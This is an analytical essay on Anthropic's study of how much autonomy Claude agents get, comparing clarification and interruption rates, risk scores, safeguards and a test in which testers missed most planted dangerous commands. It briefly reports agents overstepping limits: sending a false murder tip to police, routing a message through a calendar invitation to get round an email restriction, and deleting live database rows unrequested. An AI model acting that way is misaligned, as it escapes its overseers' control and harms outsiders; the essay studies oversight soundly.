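*Learning curves* found that longstanding Claude users were also about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and four after it also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. People could be learning to use Claude better, but the less successful users could also have left.

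Knowledge of a particular project may also affect how people supervise agents. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents. Core developers engaged more deeply in the reviews and suggested alternative solutions, whereas peripheral developers tended to merge changes even when the checks were incomplete. Such reviews take place after the agent has finished, so Anthropic's figures for auto-approval and interruptions would not reflect them.

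## Does Claude ask questions more often than people interrupt it?

Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asks questions more often than users interrupt it. The study's text doesn't give the values on its chart, but a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), puts them at 16.4% of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1% for users' interruptions. Stanford researchers examined a different set of Claude Code sessions and found that users interrupted somewhat more often than Claude asked questions.

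Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more than twice as often as users interrupt it. These two comparisons are easy to confuse. The Decoder uses "more than twice" for the comparison between tasks, while *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a repost of the study's summary on a forum for investment professionals, gives the comparison with users. Cosmic's figures are consistent with both comparisons, since the ratio of questions to interruptions is 2.3 and the figures imply that Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

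The percentages are almost certainly shares of turns, although the chart's caption refers to 500,000 sessions. A session has around four turns, so if people interrupted 7.1% of sessions, they would interrupt about 2% of turns. But elsewhere in the study, people interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience.

The most complex tasks may be a very small part of the sample. Anthropic states that the 95% confidence interval is below 0.9% for every level of complexity. With a quarter of the 500,000 observations, the margin around 16.4% would be only about 0.2 percentage points. A margin of 0.9 points would correspond to about 6,500 observations. If the hardest tasks have the widest interval, the best-known numbers on the chart describe work that few people bring to Claude.

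The study's text doesn't compare how often Claude asks questions with how often people interrupt it on ordinary tasks. The gap must be narrower there than on complex tasks, because Claude's questions increase faster with complexity than people's interruptions do. But a section heading and the recommendations both say that Claude asks more often than people interrupt, without limiting the claim to complex tasks, and TechRadar repeats it without that limit.

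### Reasons for stopping

Anthropic also had Claude work out why each side stopped, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of its stops | Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
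| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These percentages are shares of Claude's stops, not of all its turns. If the same mix applied to the hardest tasks, Claude would stop to offer a choice in about 5.7% of turns there (35% of 16.4%).

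In the online shop, Claude's question about whether to add two discounts together or apply only the larger one belongs in the top row, because Claude doesn't know what the user wants. When Claude asks for a password, however, it may know exactly what to do but not have the access it needs. Requests for credentials, test results and diagnostic information make up a third of Claude's listed stops. Anthropic describes stopping to ask as Claude limiting its own autonomy when it could have carried on, but in many of these cases Claude probably couldn't have got much further.

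People's reasons for interrupting Claude are just as mixed. Interruptions to supply context or corrections suggest that Claude was missing something or had gone wrong, and a question might have prevented some of them. People who stop Claude because they have what they need aren't correcting it. Nearly a third of interruptions fall outside the five listed reasons, compared with 8% of Claude's stops.

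Claude's side of the table may be unreliable because it draws on a sample of "completed turns." Most completed turns presumably end because the job is done, but the table doesn't list that as a reason. Anthropic may have removed finished jobs before sorting the rest, though the main text doesn't describe this step. If it instead asked Claude to explain every turn as a pause, Claude would have given reasons for pauses that never happened, which is the weakness that Anthropic's August guidance describes. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories.

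### Does Claude know when it is unsure?

Anthropic takes the increase in questions on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns against overstating this. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features such as Plan Mode might affect the result. In Plan Mode, Claude studies the files and proposes a plan, then waits for the user to accept it before editing anything. If people use this mode more often for harder tasks, Claude will stop more often on them even if it can't judge its own uncertainty.

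Longer jobs also give Claude more chances to ask and users more chances to interrupt. If Claude had a 1% chance of stopping to ask a question at each step, however sure it was, the chance of a question would be 6.8% in a job of seven steps and 16.5% in a job of eighteen. An agent that couldn't tell when it was unsure could therefore produce an increase as large as the one Anthropic reports. Interruptions increased more slowly, which is weak evidence that Claude does recognise its own uncertainty. But people may watch a long job less closely, and a question can prevent an interruption by ending the turn before the user sees anything to object to.

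To find out whether Claude asks questions at the right times, someone would have to judge whether a question was necessary at each turn. Those judgments would give Claude's *precision*, the share of its questions that were necessary, and its *recall*, the share of necessary questions that it asked.

Imagine 100 difficult turns, 20 of which depend on something only the user knows. Two agents each ask 16 questions, at most one per turn:

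| | Questions asked | Necessary ones among them | Precision | Necessary ones missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 16 | 14 | 88% | 6 | 70% |
| Agent B | 16 | 3 | 19% | 17 | 15% |

Anthropic's chart would show both agents at 16%, even though Agent A is useful and Agent B does about as well as one that asks at random. Agent B also guesses in 17 cases where it should have checked.

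*CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to ask, tested several methods on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. Some methods asked about equally often when instructions were vague, but differed substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed across the whole mixture.

Whether a question is necessary is partly a matter of opinion. A reasonable test is that different answers would lead to different programs and Claude couldn't have found the answer itself. The discount question passes. Asking the shop owner which file calculates the total fails, because Claude can search for it. The owner also has to be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) considers this separately from the information's value. It takes 700 programming tasks with details missing and uses Shapley values to estimate how much each kind of detail contributes to success. These values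 average the effect of adding one item over all the combinations of other items that might already be present. The paper then examines which questions users can answer. An agent that asks the shop owner how to lock a database record may have found a real gap in its instructions, but the stop is wasted if the owner doesn't know.

### Tests of when Claude asks

Anthropic hasn't published precision or recall for Claude Code's questions in real use. The outside tests are small or artificial, and they mostly suggest that Claude asks too few questions.

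The smallest comes from *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), which presents a coding agent that learns when a particular developer wants to be consulted. The paper compares this agent with Claude Code on two programming tasks involving eleven file changes. Claude Code was given written instructions from an imaginary cautious developer, and another Claude model, acting as judge, decided that four of the changes required a check with that developer. Claude Code checked before two of the four and never checked needlessly (100% precision, 50% recall). The two changes it let through altered how other code must call a function, a kind of change its instructions had told it to review. Without instructions, it never checked. The Hedwig agent caught all four changes but also made two unnecessary checks.

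Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and the test is more about following rules than recognising uncertainty. But it does show why a count of stops is a poor guide. Claude Code was right to stop both times it did, but looking only at those stops would not reveal the two other cases where it should have stopped.

ClarifyCodeBench, a test of programming tasks with ambiguous instructions, is more relevant to this question. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 rounds of clarification per task, compared with 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1.26 for its older GPT-4o. Each task on which Claude asked a question had at least one round, so it asked on at most 29% of tasks. On the rest, it picked an interpretation and started writing code. The best model succeeded on about 30% of tasks with one ambiguity and about 8% of those with two.

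Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, came out in September 2025 and was in use during the period Anthropic studied. Designers of ambiguity tests also choose instructions that need a clarifying question, while real requests may need one much less often. Low recall on the test is compatible with Claude asking questions 16% of the time on hard work in practice.

*CONTRA* (2026) used the same test in October to evaluate a method that checks whether a possible question would change the program's behaviour before putting it to the user. With the same underlying model, it achieved higher recall than Claude Code, and a higher F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

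F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Agent A above would score 0.78 and Agent B 0.17. *CONTRA* also reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Since this result concerns the software around the model, a better-designed product might lead Claude to ask more good questions without further training.

### The Stanford sessions

The strongest evidence against Anthropic's finding comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions that developers chose to share. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that saves each session alongside the project's code on GitHub. The projects are public, so the logs are too. They contain more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The researchers first published the collection in April 2026 and extended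 it in September.

The researchers used only the Claude Code data, about 69% of the total, for their comparison with Anthropic. They divided the sessions by who wrote the code that the developer finally saved: the developer alone, the developer and the agent together, or the agent almost entirely. In the September version, Claude asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns across these groups, so developers who left almost all the code to Claude got hardly any more questions than those who wrote it themselves. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns.

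In the April version, Claude asked in only 1.4% of turns overall. The increase since then is probably due more to changes in how the researchers counted, or in which developers had joined, than to changes in Claude, because the September version describes all the rates as fairly stable from January onwards.

The overall interruption rate, around 4.5% of turns, is close to the 5% that Anthropic found among newcomers but well below the 9% it found among experienced users. The main disagreement with Anthropic's findings is about how often Claude asks questions.

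The Stanford data are consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude asks more often on harder work. Agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or restructured, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. The writing turns were longer, averaging 6.3 minutes against 3.5, but agents still asked about 40% more often per minute of work. This is only loose support, because writing code isn't necessarily a complex task.

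Baumann and colleagues also measured objections made after Claude had finished, which Anthropic's chart leaves out. In about 46% of turns, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that the result was broken. The researchers call this pushback, and it was ten times as common as interruption. Adding the two gives the 50% in the paper's abstract.

The 46% rate counts changes to the requirements as corrections, so it doesn't mean that Claude got nearly half its work wrong. A user who says "actually, let's do it another way" may have had no complaint about the first attempt. The labels are also imperfect because a small language model assigned them. Two people who labelled 90 prompts by hand agreed 94% of the time on whether each was pushback, but the model matched the agreed human answers only 79% of the time on a set of 100. If it made mistakes at the same rate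 across the whole collection, the true figure would be 67% if every mistake was a missed pushback message, or 25% if every mistake was an ordinary message labelled as pushback, which is still several times the interruption rate. *Large Language Model Hacking*, another paper led by Baumann, warns against taking such labels at face value.

In some of this pushback, users must be answering questions that Claude never asked. Suppose one pushback message in ten supplied a fact that Claude should have requested. In 1,000 turns, Claude would have missed about 46 questions and asked in 31 turns. Even if it had good reason to ask all 31 times, it would have asked about 40% of the questions it should have. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but researchers could measure the real one by reading a few hundred of the public corrections. Anthropic's interruption data can't provide this estimate because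 it excludes every mistake that users noticed after Claude had stopped.

The collection has its own biases. It covers 589 people, who contributed an average of about 30 sessions each, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. If a developer abandons everything the agent produced, the session is never saved to the project. The collection therefore excludes any interruptions in those sessions, and the true interruption rate among these developers may be higher.

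### Why do the two studies disagree?

Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't explain it. Part of it arises because the 16.4% covers only the hardest tasks, while the 3% is an average over all tasks, including requests to save a file or explain a line. Anthropic's average over all tasks must be lower than 16.4%, perhaps much lower if hard tasks are rare. The difference in tasks can't by itself explain why interruptions exceed questions in one study and not in the other.

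The studies also define a question differently. Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which shows the user a question with a set of possible answers. Baumann and colleagues label Claude's clarification stops with the name of this tool, so they appear to count only questions asked through it. Claude can also end its reply with a question in ordinary text, such as "Should I add the discounts together?", which would look like a finished turn in the Stanford data. Anthropic had Claude read the pauses in context, and some of the reasons Anthropic lists for them suit ordinary text better than a menu, such as asking the user to run a test and report the result.

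There is reasonably good evidence that the two methods differ in this way. How much the difference matters is conjecture, because neither paper reports how often Claude asks questions in plain text. If Claude used the tool only to offer choices between approaches, Anthropic's 16.4% would fall to the 5.7% calculated earlier, which is below the Stanford rate for writing code.

The definition of a turn is another known difference, though it probably matters less. In Anthropic's study, a question ends the turn. In the Stanford data, Claude can use the question tool, get an answer and continue within the same turn. If Claude asks only one question per request, this difference lowers Anthropic's figure. For example, if 16 of 100 requests led to one question each, the Stanford method would give 16%, while Anthropic's would count 116 turns and give 13.8%. Several questions in the same request could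 raise Anthropic's figure, but getting from 3.1% to 16.4% this way would take more than six questions in every request where Claude asks any.

Whether Claude asks questions more often than people interrupt it could depend on how Plan Mode is counted. In the April version of the Stanford data, 32% of interrupted turns broke off just after Claude had presented a finished plan. The researchers count these as interruptions because the user redirected Claude before it could start. But Claude had stopped to show the plan, so Anthropic could reasonably have classed the same event as Claude offering a choice or seeking approval.

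Applying that 32% to the September figures would lower interruptions from 4.5% to about 3.1% of turns and raise Claude's stops from about 3.1% to 4.5%, the same order Anthropic found. This calculation mixes two versions of the data, and nothing in the study's main text confirms that Anthropic classed plans this way. But it does show that the Stanford result is too close to settle which side stops the work more often.

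The users differ too. Anthropic's chart covers all of Claude Code's interactive users, including beginners. There are so many of them (some 235,000 in Anthropic's June sample alone) that no one person could affect the results much, whereas a few dozen busy developers could noticeably change the Stanford rates. The most common type of user in the Stanford data was the "expert nitpicker," who has a stable goal and gives precise technical corrections. Claude may have less to ask such people, but this is untested, and the amount of pushback suggests that even their first instructions left plenty out.

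Changes over time are a weaker explanation. Anthropic's study covers late 2025 to early 2026, and the Stanford sessions run from January to September 2026. If Claude had gradually stopped asking during 2026, the Stanford rate should have fallen, but it stayed fairly level. A drop just before the Stanford collection began could also explain the difference, but there is no evidence of one. Entire.io launched its tool publicly only on 10 February, so the few weeks covered by both datasets contain little Stanford data from outside the company.

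The product did change in ways that affect the count. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Changelog* dates the question tool to version 2.0.21, in October 2025. In any earlier sessions in Anthropic's sample, Claude could ask questions only in plain text, which a count based on the tool would miss. In July 2026, Thariq, the member of the Claude Code team who built the tool, wrote that people had complained about it unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that a change meant to help should have been optional from the start. So the number of questions depends partly on decisions by Anthropic's product team and partly on how unsure Claude is. But a change made that summer can't explain the low Stanford rate in the spring.

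Researchers could resolve much of this easily because the Stanford logs are public. They could count the turns that end with a question in plain text, sort the tasks by complexity, and treat responses to plans separately. If Claude's rate on hard tasks rose to near 16%, the two studies would largely agree. Anthropic could help by publishing how many of its clarification stops used the question tool and how many happened in Plan Mode.

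## How risky are the actions, and how often is a person involved?

In Claude Code, Anthropic can count how often people interrupt and how often Claude asks questions. It can't do this for the agents that customers build on its API, so it had Claude assess each of the 998,481 sampled tool calls using the context around the call. Claude estimated that the vast majority of calls were low-risk, 73% had a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic calls its headline numbers "reassuring" but warns that such averages can hide the riskier and more autonomous deployments.

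### Scores for risk and autonomy

Claude gave each call two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent appears to be carrying out explicit human instructions, and a high one that it appears to be operating independently. These are some of the clusters that Anthropic published, with their mean scores:

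| What the agents did | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved patients' medical records for users who asked | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Released bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checked that a system was running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The agents that fetch medical records act on request, so their autonomy is low, but a mistake could reveal a patient's illness to a stranger. The trading agents act much more independently, yet their risk score is half as high. Anthropic doesn't explain individual scores. Claude may have scored the trades lower because they appeared small or simulated, or because losses would fall on the person who set up the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a 2026 paper on delegated action, points out that clients, passengers and other outsiders may bear the effects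 of an action without seeing the request behind it. A single risk score doesn't distinguish who would be harmed from how severe the harm would be.

Stein argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. The trading agents would presumably score much lower if their owners dictated every trade. Claude has to infer such arrangements from one call and its context. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes inspecting an agent's code instead to assess its potential impact and built-in oversight. That could reveal an approval step missing from the conversation, but Anthropic can see little of the software its customers build.

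The scores are useful for ranking actions, as Anthropic intends, but they don't measure harm. They have no unit, so a 6 isn't three times as bad as a 2. The definition of the risk score also concerns what could happen if an action goes wrong, whereas the harm to expect from a cluster also depends on how often that happens:

expected harm = number of calls × chance of a mistake × average damage per mistake.

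A cluster with a lower risk score can do more total damage than one with a higher score if agents do that kind of work much more often. For example, if 1% of calls go wrong, a cluster with a score of 2, a million calls and a cost of $10 per error would lose $100,000. A cluster with a score of 6, a thousand calls and a cost of $1,000 per error would lose $10,000.

Averaging can also hide the dangerous calls within a cluster. If 990 calls score 2 and ten score 10, the mean is 2.08. Some harm also comes only from calls in combination. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a series of individually permitted calls can lead to an outcome nobody would permit. In a March submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Anthropic (2026) described an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents,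 public information and offer letters. Each file it opens could get a low risk score.

Most clusters have low risk scores, while autonomy scores vary more widely. Few clusters score high on both. The riskiest tend to involve security, financial transactions or medical information. Among the published examples, the highest mean risk score is 6.0, for a security cluster with an autonomy score of 8.0. Another security cluster has a similar description and an autonomy score of 8.3, but a risk score of only 3.3. Claude may have given it a lower risk score because its name identifies the work as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

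### Irreversible actions

The study's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 tool calls, and the sample is only part of Anthropic's traffic. If Anthropic's customers made 100 million tool calls in a day (an invented figure), about 800,000 would be irreversible at that rate. If one in a thousand of those were a mistake, agents would make 800 irreversible mistakes a day.

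A small share of calls can also affect a large share of jobs. If every call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that makes 40 calls in a session would have about a 27% chance of making at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992^40 ≈ 0.27). In practice, irreversible calls must be concentrated in certain jobs. An agent that looks up an order, checks the refund policy and emails the customer makes one irreversible call in three, the email, while a coding agent may make none in a hundred.

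Software engineering probably keeps the overall share of irreversible calls low. In its account of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic notes that people can review edits inside a project through version control, which keeps a record of earlier versions. If the software half of the sample contained no irreversible calls, the rate in the other half would be 1.6%. The overall share could therefore rise as agents spread to other fields, even if the agents in each field kept behaving as they do now.

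A single irreversible mistake can wipe out hours of correct work, according to *POLAR* (2026), which presents a check that blocks tool calls with no acceptable way to undo them. Messages to outsiders are one example. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October that its own agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

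Claude can't always determine whether an action is reversible. In its March submission, Anthropic gives deleting a production database and bulk-deleting files as examples of actions that are hard or impossible to undo, but says that whether an action is consequential often depends on context the model doesn't have. A deleted file, for example, is easy to restore only if there is a backup. Reading data can also have irreversible effects. Opening a patient's record changes nothing in the hospital's system, but if the agent shows the record to the wrong person, nobody can undo the disclosure.

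Because so few calls were marked irreversible, small labelling errors could greatly change the count. Sampling error is only about 175 calls either way. But if Claude wrongly marked 0.8% of reversible calls as irreversible, it would report about 8,000 irreversible calls even if there were none. If it made no such mistakes but recognised only half of the irreversible calls, the real number would be about 16,000.

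The main text doesn't report how many of those 8,000 irreversible calls had no person involved, which would be more useful to know. About 270,000 calls in the sample had no person involved, so based on the published shares, the number could be anything from zero to all 8,000. If irreversibility and human involvement were unrelated, it would be about 2,200.

There is some reason to expect people to be involved more often when actions are risky. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", specifications that let a coding agent keep working without step-by-step prompts. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. Developers evidently try to put people where mistakes are costly. But these are written designs for coding agents, and they don't show how people respond to requests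 for approval.

### Safeguards and human involvement

Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. It found no safeguards on the agents that made the other 20%, about 200,000 calls.

A single safeguard may not be enough, or may be the wrong one. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to email but finds it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. An agent like that would presumably count towards the 80%, because its permissions are restricted.

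The 73% figure for human involvement is just as broad. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang distinguish five roles for users, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who watches it. Anthropic's figure groups together everyone who appears to be "in the loop in some way". That probably includes a shopper who asks a retailer's chatbot for a refund, who is steering the conversation but not supervising the agent on the retailer's behalf. The Decoder described the study's figures on human involvement as "human oversight", which is a stronger claim.

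*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) is an outside survey of 30 agent products. Six of them, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, often run without anyone involved during the task, because an event such as a new email starts them. That is 20% of products, close to the 27% of calls without a person in Anthropic's sample, but the similarity may well be a coincidence, since one of the six could make more calls than the other 29 products combined.

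In Anthropic's data, people were less involved in more complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement. On highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, 67% did, so the share with nobody involved was about two and a half times as high (33% against 13%).

Anthropic offers two possible explanations for why complex tasks have less human involvement. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced users may also bring more of the complex tasks, and in Claude Code they give the agent more independence. Anthropic can't test the second explanation with its API data because it can't tell how experienced the people behind the calls are.

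The labeling may contribute to the pattern, because Claude judged both complexity and human involvement from the same context. One of the study's examples of a highly complex task is "autonomously" finding unknown security flaws. If Claude tends to rate a task as more complex when nobody seems to be guiding the agent, high complexity and low human involvement will be correlated even among equally hard tasks.

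The 73% is a share of tool calls, so complex jobs weigh heavily in it. Writing a compiler might take hundreds of calls, while a one-line edit might take only two or three. If Anthropic could count jobs instead, simple tasks would make up more of the total, and the share with a person involved would probably be higher.

### Which way the errors push

Anthropic's manual check showed that Claude's labels tend to overstate human involvement. Anthropic explains that many transcripts contain text from people who aren't steering the agent, such as a comment that the agent is moderating. It therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

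The true share of calls involving a person depends heavily on the size of this error. Suppose Claude never misses a person who is there, but wrongly sees one in a proportion *e* of the other calls. If the measured share is 73%, the true share would be 66% with an *e* of 20%, and 46% with an *e* of 50%. The main text doesn't report *e*, so the measured share gives an upper limit for human involvement but no lower limit.

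These mistakes could make the gap between simple and complex tasks look smaller or larger than it is. If Claude wrongly saw a person in 20% of the calls that had none, for both kinds of task, the true shares would be about 84% for simple tasks and 59% for complex ones, a wider gap than the one reported. But Claude may make this mistake more often on simple tasks, such as moderating a comment, which would exaggerate the gap. The mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it. Even if Claude made none on complex tasks, it would have to make them in about 61% of the simple calls that had no person involved to account for the whole gap.

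Anthropic is inconsistent about which figure the bound applies to. In the main text, 80% is the share of calls from agents with any safeguard, and 73% is the share with a person in the loop. But in a footnote, it says that 80% should be an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight, because Claude often overestimated human involvement. The 73% figure would be the more natural bound on human oversight, and a tighter one. It also isn't clear that 80% is an upper bound on calls with safeguards, because restricted permissions don't require a person and some safeguards are outside the context Claude can see. The true share of calls with a safeguard could be above or below 80%.

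Anthropic can't see human review that takes place after a call, such as a clerk checking refunds, so the 73% figure leaves it out. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the involvement visible in the context of a call, but not on all human review. If Claude wrongly saw a person in a fifth of the calls that had none, and staff later reviewed a fifth of the calls that had none, the two errors would cancel and 73% would be the correct share of calls with either involvement or later review.

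Tests and simulations probably make agents look more dangerous than they are. Anthropic can't separate them from real actions and believes many of the apparent data thefts are evaluations. An email to an imaginary customer would also count as irreversible, which inflates the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions. Some of the odder clusters may be tests too. One, with a risk score of 4.8, involves moving containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory, which could be the work of a robot or a scenario written to test a model. But Claude may also give a real action too low a score because the action looks like a test.

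Tests could make human involvement look either lower or higher than it is. An automated test with nobody present adds to the count of tool calls made without a person, even if people will supervise the finished product. A test in which another program plays the customer may lead Claude to conclude that a person was involved when none was.

Anthropic's privacy rule removes rare uses however high their risk scores, so the range of risk looks narrower than it is. This shouldn't much affect the three headline percentages if, as seems likely, Anthropic counted them over the whole sample. The picture of the extremes is less reliable, because the rule may leave out rare but real uses, and some of the alarming clusters that remain may be tests.

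Claude can correctly label a person as involved even when that person has little influence on the result. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. The researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour particular options, and the analysts went along with its preference 86% of the time.

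## Does approving every action work, and should rules require it?

Anthropic's February study ends with four recommendations. The one Anthropic says it is confident about is that governments should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in.

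The other three recommendations are for companies. One is to monitor agents after release, because tests before release show what an agent can do but not how people work with it. Another is to train models to recognise when they are unsure and tell the user. The last is to design products so that users can see what an agent is doing and redirect it easily.

Anthropic explains elsewhere that it places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces its choice to pause. It also says that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. A rule requiring approval of every action would impose that loss on all agents, however confident they were.

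Anthropic bases its advice about rules requiring approval of every action on the finding that experienced users auto-approve more and interrupt more. This finding describes what users do but doesn't measure whether they catch errors. Experienced workers in many trades skip safety steps, which doesn't prove that the steps are useless. To support the advice, Anthropic would have to compare how many mistakes get past people who approve each action with how many get past people who watch and interrupt, which the February study doesn't do.

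Anthropic sells Claude Code, and a law requiring approval prompts would make the product less useful by slowing customers down. That is a good reason to want stronger evidence for the study's advice against such a requirement, though it doesn't make the advice wrong. Some stronger evidence appeared later in 2026, mostly from Anthropic itself.

### What approval rates can show

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

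Rejections had fallen from 7% to 3%, possibly for reasons other than people becoming less careful. Claude may have proposed fewer objectionable commands. Auto mode, which replaces prompts with an automatic check, also became available that spring, so the people who still saw prompts in August may have differed from those who saw them earlier.

A high approval rate is a poor measure of attention in any case. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous ones that the user rejects, and *s* the share of safe ones that the user rejects for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another command. Then

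rejection rate = *c* × *d* + *s* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for approval of a dangerous command, and users reject 3% of the safe ones. A user who catches every dangerous command would approve 96.9% of prompts and a user who catches none would approve 97.0%, a difference too small to tell them apart.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. This may be because plans are easier to judge. If Claude plans to subtract the discount before adding tax, the owner of the online shop knows whether that is how the shop works, but can't judge whether a shell command should run. Plans also come up far less often than permission prompts.

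A user may reject a plan because they thought of something to add, rather than because they caught an error. But people seem to object readily when they can understand what they are looking at. In the Stanford sessions, too, users pushed back on Claude's work in about 46% of turns.

### The planted command

Anthropic later ran an experiment to measure how often people catch a dangerous action. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

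The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives both totals and the number of cases in which only one side stopped the command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

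With this many testers, the sampling margin around 13.6% is about two percentage points, but it is less clear how well the result applies to ordinary users. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

The test also covers only dangerous commands, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also count the safe commands that each side stopped. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the automatic check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

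Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit or tiredness is the likely cause of the drop if Anthropic chose the moment of the switch at random, but its post doesn't say that it did. The testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The 17% is arguably the more important number, because fatigue can't be the main problem if people who had seen few prompts still missed about five dangerous commands out of six. Showing users fewer prompts of the same kind might bring them back to that level, which would still be poor.

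The table also shows that requiring both a person and the automatic check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone, raising the success rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's advice, since 1,053 people would have had to approve every action to stop six more commands. But people may add more outside such a test. For example, the shop owner might know that a folder holds the only copy of last year's orders, even if nobody has told Claude.

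The experiment supports replacing human approval with a better check, but not removing checks altogether. With no check, all 1,053 commands would have run instead of the 910 that the testers let through, about 16% more.

### Automatic checking becomes the default

Anthropic cited these results when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans in August. In late October it began extending the default to most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing that.

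The company still recommends that people personally review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. That is hard to reconcile with a test in which people missed most of the dangerous commands. People may do much better when they review a few changes they know matter than when they click through dozens, but the experiment didn't test this.

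Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

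The 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, those rates would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful automatic ones, so auto mode would be no safer. Users also choose their mode. If they keep manual approval for their riskiest jobs, manual sessions will look worse even if approval helps.

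Anthropic also gives business reasons for the change. Among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. These people chose to use auto mode, so they may already have been more productive.

### What developers admit to approving

Fewer prompts might matter less if developers carefully checked the finished code. In the developer survey by Wu and colleagues, half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Nearly as many (46%) worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

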